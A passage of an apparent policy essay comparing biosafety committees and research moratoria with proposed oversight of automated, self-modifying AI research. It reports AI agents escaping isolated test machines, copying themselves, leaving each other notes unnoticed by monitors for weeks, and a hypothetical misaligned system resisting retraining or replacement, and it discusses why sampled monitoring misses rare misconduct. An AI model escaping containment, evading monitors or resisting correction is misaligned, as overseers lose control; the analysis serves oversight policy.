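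However, the boundaries between levels are not much clearer than those in the American policy. AlphaEvolve fits level 2 because users set its goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed goal, but its agents changed their own structure, so it belongs in both levels 2 and 3. The student's timetable program also falls in level 2 and would need isolation and logs, which seems excessive for homework. The self-editing assistant doesn't fit the scheme easily because it isn't doing AI research.

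Whether the company reaches level 4, and so needs a licence, depends on how one measures "most" of the research. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, which suggests level 4. But the essay stresses that people at Anthropic still choose the research questions and judge which results matter. If those decisions count for more than the code, the company is below level 4. A company that wanted to avoid the licence would presumably give the decisions more weight.

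### Lists, forecasts and permissions

With a list, researchers can easily check whether an experiment is covered, but lists go out of date. The list of 15, for example, omitted SARS and MERS. A definition based on consequences can cover dangers nobody has named, but to apply it, someone has to predict what the experiment is meant to find out.

Mistaken forecasts can be costly even if reviewers are good at their job. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would turn out to be dangerous. Reviewers correctly identify 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. They will flag

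$$0.8\times 10 + 0.1\times 990 = 107$$

proposals, only 8 of which are dangerous, and miss 2. A list that happened to include 6 of the dangerous proposals and 30 of the harmless ones would flag just 36, but miss 4. These numbers are invented. They illustrate a general problem with rare dangers, which is that most alarms will be false unless reviewers are extremely accurate. Whether it is worth holding up 69 more harmless proposals to catch 2 more dangerous ones depends on how much damage those 2 could do.

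But Gronvall's objection applies to only part of the American definition. The policy covers research that seeks a dangerous outcome, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. Reviewers can usually tell from the proposal what the researchers seek. The ferret researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and Air and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could copy themselves to other machines. A rule covering experiments that deliberately test self-replication would have applied to the second project from the start.

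The word "achieves" means the rule depends on observing results instead of predicting them. A laboratory that gets an unexpected result must stop and report it. AI research has an advantage here because software can record everything an agent does, but someone still has to notice the result. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for 68 days before monitoring raised the alarm, so a 24-hour deadline that started with the alarm would have fallen more than two months after the notes began.

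That leaves accidents that happen too fast for a report to help. To prevent these, an AI rule could list permissions, much as the old biology rules listed pathogens. It might require review before a system can copy its own weights, rent computers, edit the programs that score or monitor it, or change its successor's goals. Reviewers could check for these permissions before a run, without deciding whether the method counts as evolutionary. The timetable program would be exempt because it has none of them, while a company's research system would need review for each one it has.

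But a list of permissions covers what people intend to allow, and a capable agent may find a way to do more, as OpenAI's models did when they got online from isolated test machines. Reviewers would therefore also need to test what the agent can do without permission, which brings back some of the forecasting the list was meant to avoid.

Such a list would also need to be revised much more often than the biological ones. The list of 15 pathogens lasted for years, and the 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years. In the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, the newer Claude model usually succeeded, while one released nine months earlier rarely did. If a regulator had looked at the older model and decided that copying needed no special permission, that decision would have been out of date before the next annual review.

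## How well institutional biosafety committees work

Any rule on AI experiments needs someone to apply it to actual projects. In American biology, institutional biosafety committees do most of this, under rules that NIH introduced nearly 50 years ago. The committees are probably the closest thing we have to a long trial of advance review, so their record matters for any plan to use advance review in AI.

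### How a committee reviews an experiment

A biosafety committee's authority comes from NIH funding. An institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow the NIH Guidelines, which require it to have a committee (NIH, 2024). The Guidelines then apply to all such research at the institution, whoever funds it. If the institution breaks the rules, NIH can cut its funding for this kind of research or require NIH approval for every project. NIH only encourages organisations it doesn't fund to follow the same rules.

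The committee must have at least five members who between them understand the technology and can judge its risks. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community, as local health officials might. Members may not take part in approving a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in. If the institution works at either of the two highest biosafety levels, the committee must also include a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories.

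The approval a researcher needs depends on the experiment:

| What the researcher wants to do | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Give a microbe a drug resistance it doesn't naturally acquire, if this could make a disease harder to control | Public notice, then approval by NIH's director and the committee |
| Clone genes for extremely potent toxins | Approval by NIH's policy office and the committee |
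| Put recombinant DNA into human volunteers | Approval by the committee |
| Modify microbes that cause human disease, or work with gene drives | Approval by the committee |
| Modify harmless microbes | Notice to the committee when work starts; it reviews the project afterwards |
| Use synthetic DNA that can't copy itself, alter a genome or produce a potent toxin | Nothing under these rules |

The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who can't work out their category to register the experiment anyway.

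The committee also approves the level of containment. It starts from four risk groups, which run from microbes that don't make healthy adults ill to those that cause lethal diseases that usually can't be treated. Then it adjusts for what the researchers plan to do. For instance, researchers can grow dengue viruses in an ordinary level 2 laboratory, but NIH recommends more containment for transmission experiments. If an organism combines DNA from several sources, the committee should consider the most dangerous source first and assume that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. NIH still calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

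Suppose a virologist wants to put one gene from a deadly H5N1 strain into a milder influenza virus. She makes an initial risk assessment, proposes a containment level and submits her protocol. The committee checks her assessment, her laboratory and her staff's training. A committee member who works on the project can answer questions but has no part in the decision. The work could go ahead at an enhanced form of level 3. If she asks for level 2, the committee should look for evidence from at least two kinds of animal that the new virus is weaker than the H5N1 strain.

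Oversight continues after approval. The committee manual at Arizona State University (2024) has sections on how long approval lasts, revisions, renewal and termination. The virologist must go back to the committee before changing her protocol, and if she later wants to make the virus resist antiviral drugs, she needs federal approval too. She must report a possible exposure at biosafety level 3 immediately, and other significant accidents within 30 days.

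Oddly, these rules apply to a technique, so they don't cover a laboratory that grows a dangerous but unmodified pathogen, although some institutions have their committees review such work anyway. In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement that would cover natural human pathogens as well as modified ones, and would let a single committee member approve some low-risk work, according to its summary of the changes (NIH, 2026). In the full draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), "genetic modification" would also include stable changes that researchers produce by passaging, or growing a microbe through repeated rounds in cells or animals. The ferret work included passaging, which is the technique in biology that most resembles an evolutionary search.

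### What surveys and audits have found

Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed members of a biosafety association and the people listed with NIH as committee contacts. Of 1,096 people, 541 answered at least part of the survey. It asked how they divided their time between biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Of the 295 who answered that question, 205 said they spent most or all of that time on biosafety, and 17 said the same of biosecurity.

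The survey also found that institutions differed widely in whether they reviewed experiments for misuse when federal policy did not require it. At the time, the policy required these reviews only for certain work with the 15 listed agents. Twenty percent of respondents from institutions with a single biosafety professional said their institution reviewed other experiments too, compared with 56 percent from institutions with five or more. The figure was 27 percent for private companies and 46 percent for public institutions.

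Respondents also gave the federal policies low ratings for reducing risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, the dual-use policy averaged 2.80 and the 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens averaged 2.65. These are the opinions of people who run the system, many of whom skipped questions, so we can't use them to determine how often committees make the right decision.

Committee minutes could help researchers judge how well the committees work. Institutions used to release minutes only on request, but NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires them to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. Researchers could count how often committees ask for changes, raise containment or turn a project down, and compare how different committees handle similar experiments. NIH currently offers an optional template for the minutes. The draft policy would make a template compulsory, which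 should make comparisons easier.

In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how four agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services review pathogen research. It found their procedures generally consistent with standard biosafety guidance, but criticised how little they tell the public. For example, the agencies had sent the White House details of the risks they identified and the precautions they took, but had not published them. GAO worked from documents and interviews, so its findings are about whether sensible procedures exist, and an agency that followed them could still misjudge a virus.

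### Four projects in more than seven years

The 2017 framework added a federal review for the most worrying proposals. When a funding agency thought a project might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it was supposed to refer it to a group at the health department, whose advice wasn't binding. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that the group had reviewed three proposals by January 2023. By July 2025 it had reviewed four, according to GAO. Researchers changed three of the four or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the other.

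Four is a very small number compared with the amount of research NIH supported on agents on the dual-use list. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 such proposals and projects a year, which makes 1,300 to 1,950 over the six and a half years that this figure covers, with some projects probably counted more than once. Federal review was therefore rare, but the comparison doesn't show how many projects should have had it. Most work on a listed agent doesn't make it more dangerous, and the list includes toxins, which can't cause a pandemic.

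The survey by Gillum and colleagues gives more reason for concern. In it, 63 respondents said their workplace did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and another 44 didn't know. Some of the 63 probably worked at the same institutions, and some may have interpreted the term more loosely than the government did, but the number is still hard to reconcile with four.

The framework's wording may be part of the explanation. It applied if researchers "reasonably anticipated" such a pathogen, but nobody had defined that phrase. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the policy unclear about how the department reviewed proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* lists GAO's remedies, which included a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and more public information about who reviews proposals. The department had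 adopted neither by December 2025.

A committee that reviews one project every couple of years can't learn much about what is normal. If AI research had similar committees, it would be better to also send them some routine projects, so that they could recognise an unusual one.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, Boston University researchers posted the results of an experiment to find out why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild. They had attached omicron's spike protein to the rest of an older strain. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice, while omicron killed none. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that the original strain killed all six mice that received it, while the hybrid killed eight of ten.

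The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work, which the researchers did in a level 3 laboratory. But Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds much of this field, had not known the project involved a hybrid virus. Erbelding, an official at the institute, said that with proper notice it could have sent the project for federal review, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

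Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, replied that the university didn't need to clear the experiment with NIH because it had used its own money (Branswell, 2022, *BU lab wasn’t required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*). Corley admitted that the rules were "a murky world", and Scientific American found it unclear whether the researchers had broken any.

Everyone involved may have followed the rules as they understood them. The committee's authority covers all recombinant work at an institution that receives NIH money for such work, so it reviewed the experiment regardless of who paid. The 2017 framework covered decisions about federal funding. The university therefore needed a local review of whether the laboratory could contain the virus, but on Corley's reading it didn't need federal review of whether the virus was worth making.

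People also disagreed about whether the experiment had made the virus more dangerous. The hybrid was deadlier to mice than omicron but apparently less deadly than the original strain. Boston University compared it with the original and said the research had made the virus less dangerous. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, thought the work valuable but worried about a form of omicron that evaded many antibodies and was more harmful than the existing one. Defenders told The Washington Post that such experiments were fairly routine (*Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly*).

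The mouse deaths give the university's comparison only weak support. Two of the 16 mice that received the hybrid or the original survived, and both had received the hybrid. If the two viruses were equally deadly, the chance of this would still be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{2}}{\binom{16}{2}}=\frac{45}{120}=37.5\%.$$

The hybrid may well have been less deadly, but the experiment was too small to show it. A committee deciding beforehand has even less evidence, and it also has to choose which parent virus to compare the new one with. An AI committee would face the same choice if merging two models produced a system more capable than one parent and less capable than the other.

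Since the dispute, the government has replaced the framework twice, in 2024 and 2026. GAO has also repeatedly asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research on pathogens with pandemic potential, but as of December 2025 the government had not created one.

### Better at containment than at saying no

Committees seem to work best when they have something concrete to check, such as airflow, equipment, training or an emergency plan. A shared handbook covers these things, and an inspector can check them in person. Committees also give local people some say. In Boston, a city health board reviewed the coronavirus project alongside the committee. According to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*, safety concerns kept the same laboratory from doing level 4 work for a decade after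 its completion in 2008. A national office would probably find it harder to give one neighbourhood's worries that much weight.

Misuse is harder for biosafety committees to judge, because whether someone could turn a result into a weapon depends on who might want to and what they already know, and most biosafety staff spend little time on such questions. The government has treated reviewing for misuse as a partly separate job. Since 2014, institutions working with the 15 listed agents have needed a review entity for dual-use research, though the biosafety committee could fill that role. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up the expert panels that the July 2026 policy requires, according to Granted's *Every Institution With Federal Life Sciences Funding* (2026).

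Refusing a colleague's project is also awkward. The conflict rule excludes people who work on the project, but not their friends, their rivals or the head of their department. On a committee of five, three members can be employees, enough to outvote both outsiders if a simple majority decides. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a Canadian study of the committees that approve animal experiments and have a similar position in a university. The researchers interviewed 28 members at four universities and found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests. They also thought heavy workloads might affect the reviews. This is only indirect evidence about biosafety committees, but the same pressures apply to them.

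Defenders can fairly reply that the number of refusals is a poor measure of how well the committees work. Officials told GAO that the agencies' own committees withhold approval until the researcher has addressed every concern, so a bad proposal normally becomes a better one. The federal record is consistent with this, since three of the four referred projects survived in changed form. But a committee unwilling to refuse anything would produce a similar record. To tell whether the committees are effective, someone would have to read what they asked for and judge whether it made the work safer.

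They also reply that nobody can count the accidents that committees prevented. None of GAO's sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that COVID-19 had. A clean record is also less informative if people don't report accidents, and *The Biosafety Research Road Map* notes that only a few countries require laboratories to report infections.

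Even perfect reporting would not settle the matter quickly, because accidents are so rare. The American record that Lipsitch and Inglesby used implies about 0.002 infections per laboratory-year. Suppose that good review halves this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about

$$T=7.84\times\frac{0.002+0.001}{(0.002-0.001)^2}\approx 23{,}500$$

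laboratory-years with good review, and as many without it. The whole record contained 2,044.

Near misses are much more common and would be easier to learn from. NIH's draft policy would set up a national centre to collect confidential reports of them, and NIH promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless someone was infected or something escaped into the environment. AI researchers could collect such reports more easily, because their systems already keep logs. They could also test reviewers by giving them the plans for an experiment that went wrong elsewhere, with the outcome removed, and checking whether the reviewers spot the weakness. OpenAI's test machines, which could reach the internet through an internal package server, would make a good first case.

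### Ethics review of AI research

AI researchers have already tried some review of their own. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. When a paper had strong technical reviews but a reviewer had raised an ethical concern, the organisers asked specialists to look at it. They did this for 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted that year and rejected four on ethical grounds. They required changes to several others, such as removing a problematic dataset.

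This shows that AI researchers will sometimes turn down good technical work for ethical reasons. But the experiments were already over, as they were when the biosecurity board considered the H5N1 papers, and rejected authors could still publish elsewhere. Conference review can influence what researchers do next, but it can't contain an experiment or its results.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is closer to a biosafety committee. Researchers applying to one of the university's AI grant programmes have to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and researchers receive the money only once the process is complete. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its founders reported in 2021 that 58 percent of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's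 design, and that everyone surveyed was willing to go through it again.

Those results are encouraging for a process that costs little, but they were reported by researchers whose funding depended on it, and nobody knows whether the process made their projects less harmful. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the range of people consulted, dual use and unrepresentative data, and it didn't check whether an agent could escape a sandbox.

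There is no public record of a committee like this reviewing a self-improving AI system before its first run. The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine decided for themselves that their experiment was safe. They took sensible precautions, but a biologist modifying a dangerous virus at an NIH-funded university would not have been allowed to make that decision alone.

### What an AI committee would need

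An AI committee would need both people who understand machine learning and security specialists who can try to break the sandbox. Most of the containment failures of 2026 came from software flaws or mistakes in test setup, and a panel that knew only about model training could easily have missed these problems.

A committee system for AI would also need an outside body to decide hard cases. A biosafety committee can't approve an experiment that the NIH Guidelines don't explicitly cover until NIH has decided what containment it needs. AI has no equivalent body. Without one, each company's committee would invent its own containment levels, and the differences between companies would probably be worse than those Gillum and colleagues found between institutions.

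Independence matters more in a company than in a university, because an employee who delays a new model may cost the company a great deal of money, while a professor who votes against a colleague's project may lose a friend. Outsiders should therefore have a majority, not two seats out of five, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Not every firm would need its own committee, since NIH's draft already allows an outside organisation to run biosafety committees. The outside auditors that some AI companies have agreed to hire would still be needed, and could check whether a company had followed the committee's decisions.

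An AI committee could enforce its decisions better than a biosafety committee can. A biosafety committee can withhold approval, but the researcher still has the virus. In a large AI company, software assigns jobs to chips. That software could block a covered experiment until the committee approved it, and stop it once it had used the approved amount of computing. The committee would need the authority to set these limits, and the agents in the experiment must not be able to change them.

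A committee would need to control small experiments by some means other than restricting access to large computing clusters. The Darwin Gödel Machine used paid commercial language models and didn't need a large cluster of its own, so a committee would have had to limit the researchers' accounts with the model providers.

### Approving something that will change

The hardest problem is that a self-modifying system may be quite different a week after its approval. Biosafety committees review changes, but mostly ones that researchers choose to make. NIH's draft policy would let approvals last up to three years and require researchers to return to the committee earlier if a change might affect the safety assessment. A self-modifying agent can change every few hours without any researcher deciding that it should.

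Viruses, like self-modifying AI systems, can change in ways a biosafety committee didn't approve. Committees can accept this because most laboratory barriers don't depend on what the virus can do. An air filter will stop a mutated virus about as well as the original, so the committee can choose containment for the worst descendant it considers plausible. A software barrier, however, may fail against an agent that has become better at finding flaws in software, and an experiment that selects for coding ability could produce that improvement.

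Passaging and gene drives come closer to self-modifying AI, but neither is a good model for it. In passaging, selection changes the virus, but the researcher carries out each round by hand and can examine the result before starting the next. Gene drives are genetic elements that spread through a population by biasing inheritance in their own favour. NIH tells committees to consider whether anyone can predict a gene drive's consequences, and whether strict containment should continue until there is enough safety data to relax it. Those questions would be a reasonable starting point for AI, although a self-modifying agent keeps producing new changes rather than spreading one that somebody designed.

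An AI committee would have to approve the limits of a run and the events that pause it. These events could include an agent trying to edit its monitor, requesting a new permission or suddenly scoring far higher than its parent. The final version should count as a new system and get its own review before anyone uses it outside the sandbox.

These triggers would have to be fairly accurate. If 1 percent of harmless rounds set one off, a run of 80 rounds has a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for a monthly meeting each time would make the research very slow, and companies would press for looser triggers. To avoid this, committees could adapt the single-member approvals in NIH's draft and have one independent member on call to examine each pause and restart the run if the cause is harmless. Anything that looks like an attempt to get around the controls would go to the full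 committee.

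## Halting research: the argument and the record of past moratoria

A reviewer can restart a paused run only after working out what the agents were doing. People who want to halt this research doubt that anyone will be able to work that out once AI systems do most of the work. They would stop the most dangerous projects now and let them resume when there are rules and reviewers who can apply them.

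### The case for stopping first

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much AI output there would be to review. He imagines 10,000 AI agents each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, that share falls to about one in a million by 2030.

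Reviewers don't have to read everything, since they can take samples. But sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. Suppose they read one passage in 10,000 at random, and some misconduct is visible in $k$ passages. Their chance of seeing at least one of those is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^k.$$

They have a 63 percent chance of seeing the misconduct if it shows up in 10,000 passages, but only a 1 percent chance if it shows up in 100. Even if they see it, they may not recognise its importance. Staff at OpenAI noticed some of its agents' notes in May and didn't realise how much the notes mattered.

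Other AI systems could choose what people read, but then nobody would find out what those systems missed. Lermen gives several reasons to expect misses. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and some researchers are training models to reason without words. People also tend to stop double-checking a system once it has been right a few times.

The second part of the argument is that each gain speeds up the next. If $C$ is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and progress is proportional to that ability, then

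$$\frac{dC}{dt}=kC,$$

and $C$ grows exponentially. This is less alarming than it sounds, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and computing power has grown like that for years. For the doubling time to shrink, each gain would have to speed up research more than proportionally. The equation also assumes that slow experiments, limited data and chip supply never get in the way, and Lermen acknowledges that they might.

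Even a constant doubling time is a problem if it is much shorter than the time it takes to write a rule. Lermen combines the seven-month doubling of computing power with an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing a given result needs every eight months. Together they double "effective" computing power every $\tau$ months, where

$$\frac{1}{\tau}=\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{8},\quad\text{so}\quad \tau\approx 3.7.$$

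The American government ordered a new pathogen policy in May 2025 and took more than fourteen months to publish it. At Lermen's rate, effective computing power grows about fifteenfold in that time, even if automation adds no further acceleration. If an AI rule took as long, companies would be using very different systems by the time it was published than when officials began drafting it.

Lermen also expects automation to help capabilities research more than alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A program can score an agent's code, but nobody has a comparable score for honesty. If a system far more capable than people turned out to be misaligned, it might resist retraining or replacement, and developers might be unable to go back to the previous version. Rules can follow an accident that people survive and learn from, but they would come too late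 for a failure nobody could reverse, which is the main reason to halt research before the rules exist.

Lermen doesn't call for a halt, but others who share these worries do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop.

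The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had proposed in July that superintelligence be delayed until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the United States should pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

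One weakness in the argument is that it treats review mostly as reading. A few people can check whether an agent has permission to edit its monitor or copy its own weights, even though a thousand people can't read a trillion tokens a day. The volume of output is therefore a stronger reason to halt runs in which agents could bypass their limits than to halt all automated research.

A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a great many people would die during a long delay who could otherwise have been saved. People who favour a halt can accept this and still think the risk of an irreversible failure is worse, but only if they estimate that risk to be fairly high and think the extra time would reduce it.

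### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

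The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would not require anyone to halt research, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI also endorsed the statement. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that acceleration may at some point be so high that the world will need to pace it.

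Some employees go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also signed, but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

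The statement supports part of the case for halting, because people who build these systems think they may need to slow down and currently can't coordinate to do so. It also makes an immediate halt harder to defend, since if nobody can verify that every company has slowed down, nobody can verify a complete stop either. Fudan University summarises a proposal for a conditional pause that has the same problem. It would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification, since one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

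### Four pauses in biology

Biologists have more experience of halting research, and their pauses differed in who called them and in how they ended:

| Pause | Who called it | What was to stop | How long it lasted | What ended it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven American scientists | Two kinds of experiment that join DNA from different organisms | Seven months | Agreement at the Asilomar conference | Containment principles, then NIH's guidelines of June 1976 |
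| H5N1, 2012 | Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers | Work leading to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals | One year, though they planned 60 days | The researchers declared it over | US rules for 15 listed agents, and extra federal review for some H5N1 proposals |
| Funding pause, 2014 | The White House | Federally funded work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months | NIH lifted it | The 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens |
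| Suspensions, 2025 | President Trump, by executive order | Federally funded work that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research | Still in force in September 2026 | Nothing by then | The policy of July 2026, once agencies can apply it |

The useful questions about each are whether the work stopped, whether it moved elsewhere, and whether the time produced better rules.

### Asilomar

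In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. As the techniques became easier, he and ten other scientists published a letter in July 1974. It asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

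They also said that in the meantime NIH should set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and that scientists from around the world should meet early the next year. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with containment that matched its estimated risk, including weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They continued to hold off on the most dangerous experiments.

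The pause went very well by two of the measures. Berg later said that researchers observed it universally, and the work could hardly have moved elsewhere, since few laboratories had the skills and the appeal was international. The pause also led to lasting rules. NIH is only now replacing its guidelines, nearly 50 years after introducing them, and has repeatedly loosened them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

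Berg considered Asilomar a success because it let the science continue while earning public trust. James Watson signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it because he thought the dangers were imaginary and the restrictions a waste of time. The safety record since then fits both views, because it would look much the same whether the rules worked or there had been little to prevent.

Other critics objected to who made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists' effort was commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The Asilomar organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have since argued that Asilomar turned a public question about which research a society wants into a technical one about laboratory safety that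 experts could answer among themselves.

Kennedy's objection is fair, but it's about legitimacy more than safety, and citizens in at least one place soon got a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel let the work proceed with some extra conditions. Non-experts had learned enough to decide sensibly, which is encouraging for proposals to give outsiders a majority on AI review committees.

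### The H5N1 pause

The influenza researchers said in January 2012 that they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and to let governments and other organisations decide how to oversee it. As far as anyone knows, they kept to the pause. Few laboratories did such experiments, and the signatories included most of the leading ones, so there is little sign that the work moved elsewhere. When they ended the pause in January 2013, they said that scientists should restart only in countries that had settled the conditions for the research. The United States had not yet done so, and laboratories with American funding had to wait longer.

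But the researchers had already made the viruses that caused the alarm before they paused, and journals published both papers during the pause. The pause only prevented further experiments for a year.

The rules that followed were useful but narrow. The health department's extra review applied only to H5N1 and, later, H7N9, another bird flu, so a plan to enhance the SARS virus would not have needed it. The influenza researchers, like the scientists at Asilomar, had also decided for themselves when to resume.

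### The funding pause of 2014–2017

After laboratory accidents at the CDC in 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals that breathe them in. It asked researchers with existing funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. Some of the projects allowed to continue were developing animal models of MERS that researchers needed to test vaccines.

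Whether the work moved elsewhere is more controversial. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that during the pause, NIH's infectious-disease institute kept paying for experiments of this kind on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. NIH officials have denied that this work met their definition of the paused research. Either the agency failed to apply its own pause, as Britschgi's account implies, or its definition left out work that many people would have expected it to cover. Both possibilities are a concern for anyone designing a similar pause for AI.

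The pause had a clear task. The government commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific and asked its own biosecurity board for recommendations, which the board delivered in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. Another 19 months passed before the health department adopted its new framework and NIH lifted the pause. Researchers therefore spent half of the pause waiting for officials to turn finished advice into a rule.

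The resulting framework was better than no special federal review, but the department used it for only four projects in more than seven years. A halt can therefore produce a reasonable rule that changes little in practice.

### The suspensions of 2025

President Trump signed his executive order on 5 May 2025. Two days later, NIH said in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and said it would suspend the others.

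By late July NIH had suspended about 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that involved tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. According to Huxiu, other suspended projects studied only antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens. ASM (2025), writing on behalf of 40 organisations, warned NIH that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

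Hardly any of the suspended projects were in virology, the field that had caused the concern. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers who has long opposed gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the NIH staff in charge of virology grants had failed to report the dangerous ones. He said there were dozens of such projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. NIH has said it strongly supports the order.

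The list is hard to defend even without accepting Ebright's explanation. The definition was broad enough to cover slow-spreading bacteria that doctors can treat, yet the people applying it identified very little of the virus research it was supposed to stop. The pause therefore had the drawbacks of being both too broad and too narrow, which is worse than either fault alone.

There isn't good evidence on whether the suspended teams moved their work abroad or found private money. The order required a replacement policy by 2 September 2025, but the government published it more than ten months late, in July 2026. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before the agency let him go, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. In the discussions he knew about, people mostly argued over how much the public would get to see and whether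 agencies could waive the ban.

The policy took the review of risky projects away from the agencies that fund them, which critics had wanted for years, but it didn't end the suspensions. In its July 2026 notice, NIH said flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had issued their guidance and the new review body existed. By then, scientists studying tuberculosis had lost a year of work under a definition the government had since rewritten, and they still had no date for a decision.

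### AI's own pauses

The best-known attempt to pause AI research failed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but Google was training its Gemini model that May, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced a new AI company in July.

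The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols. They also asked governments to step in if the laboratories didn't stop quickly, but none did. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He thinks current models are far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

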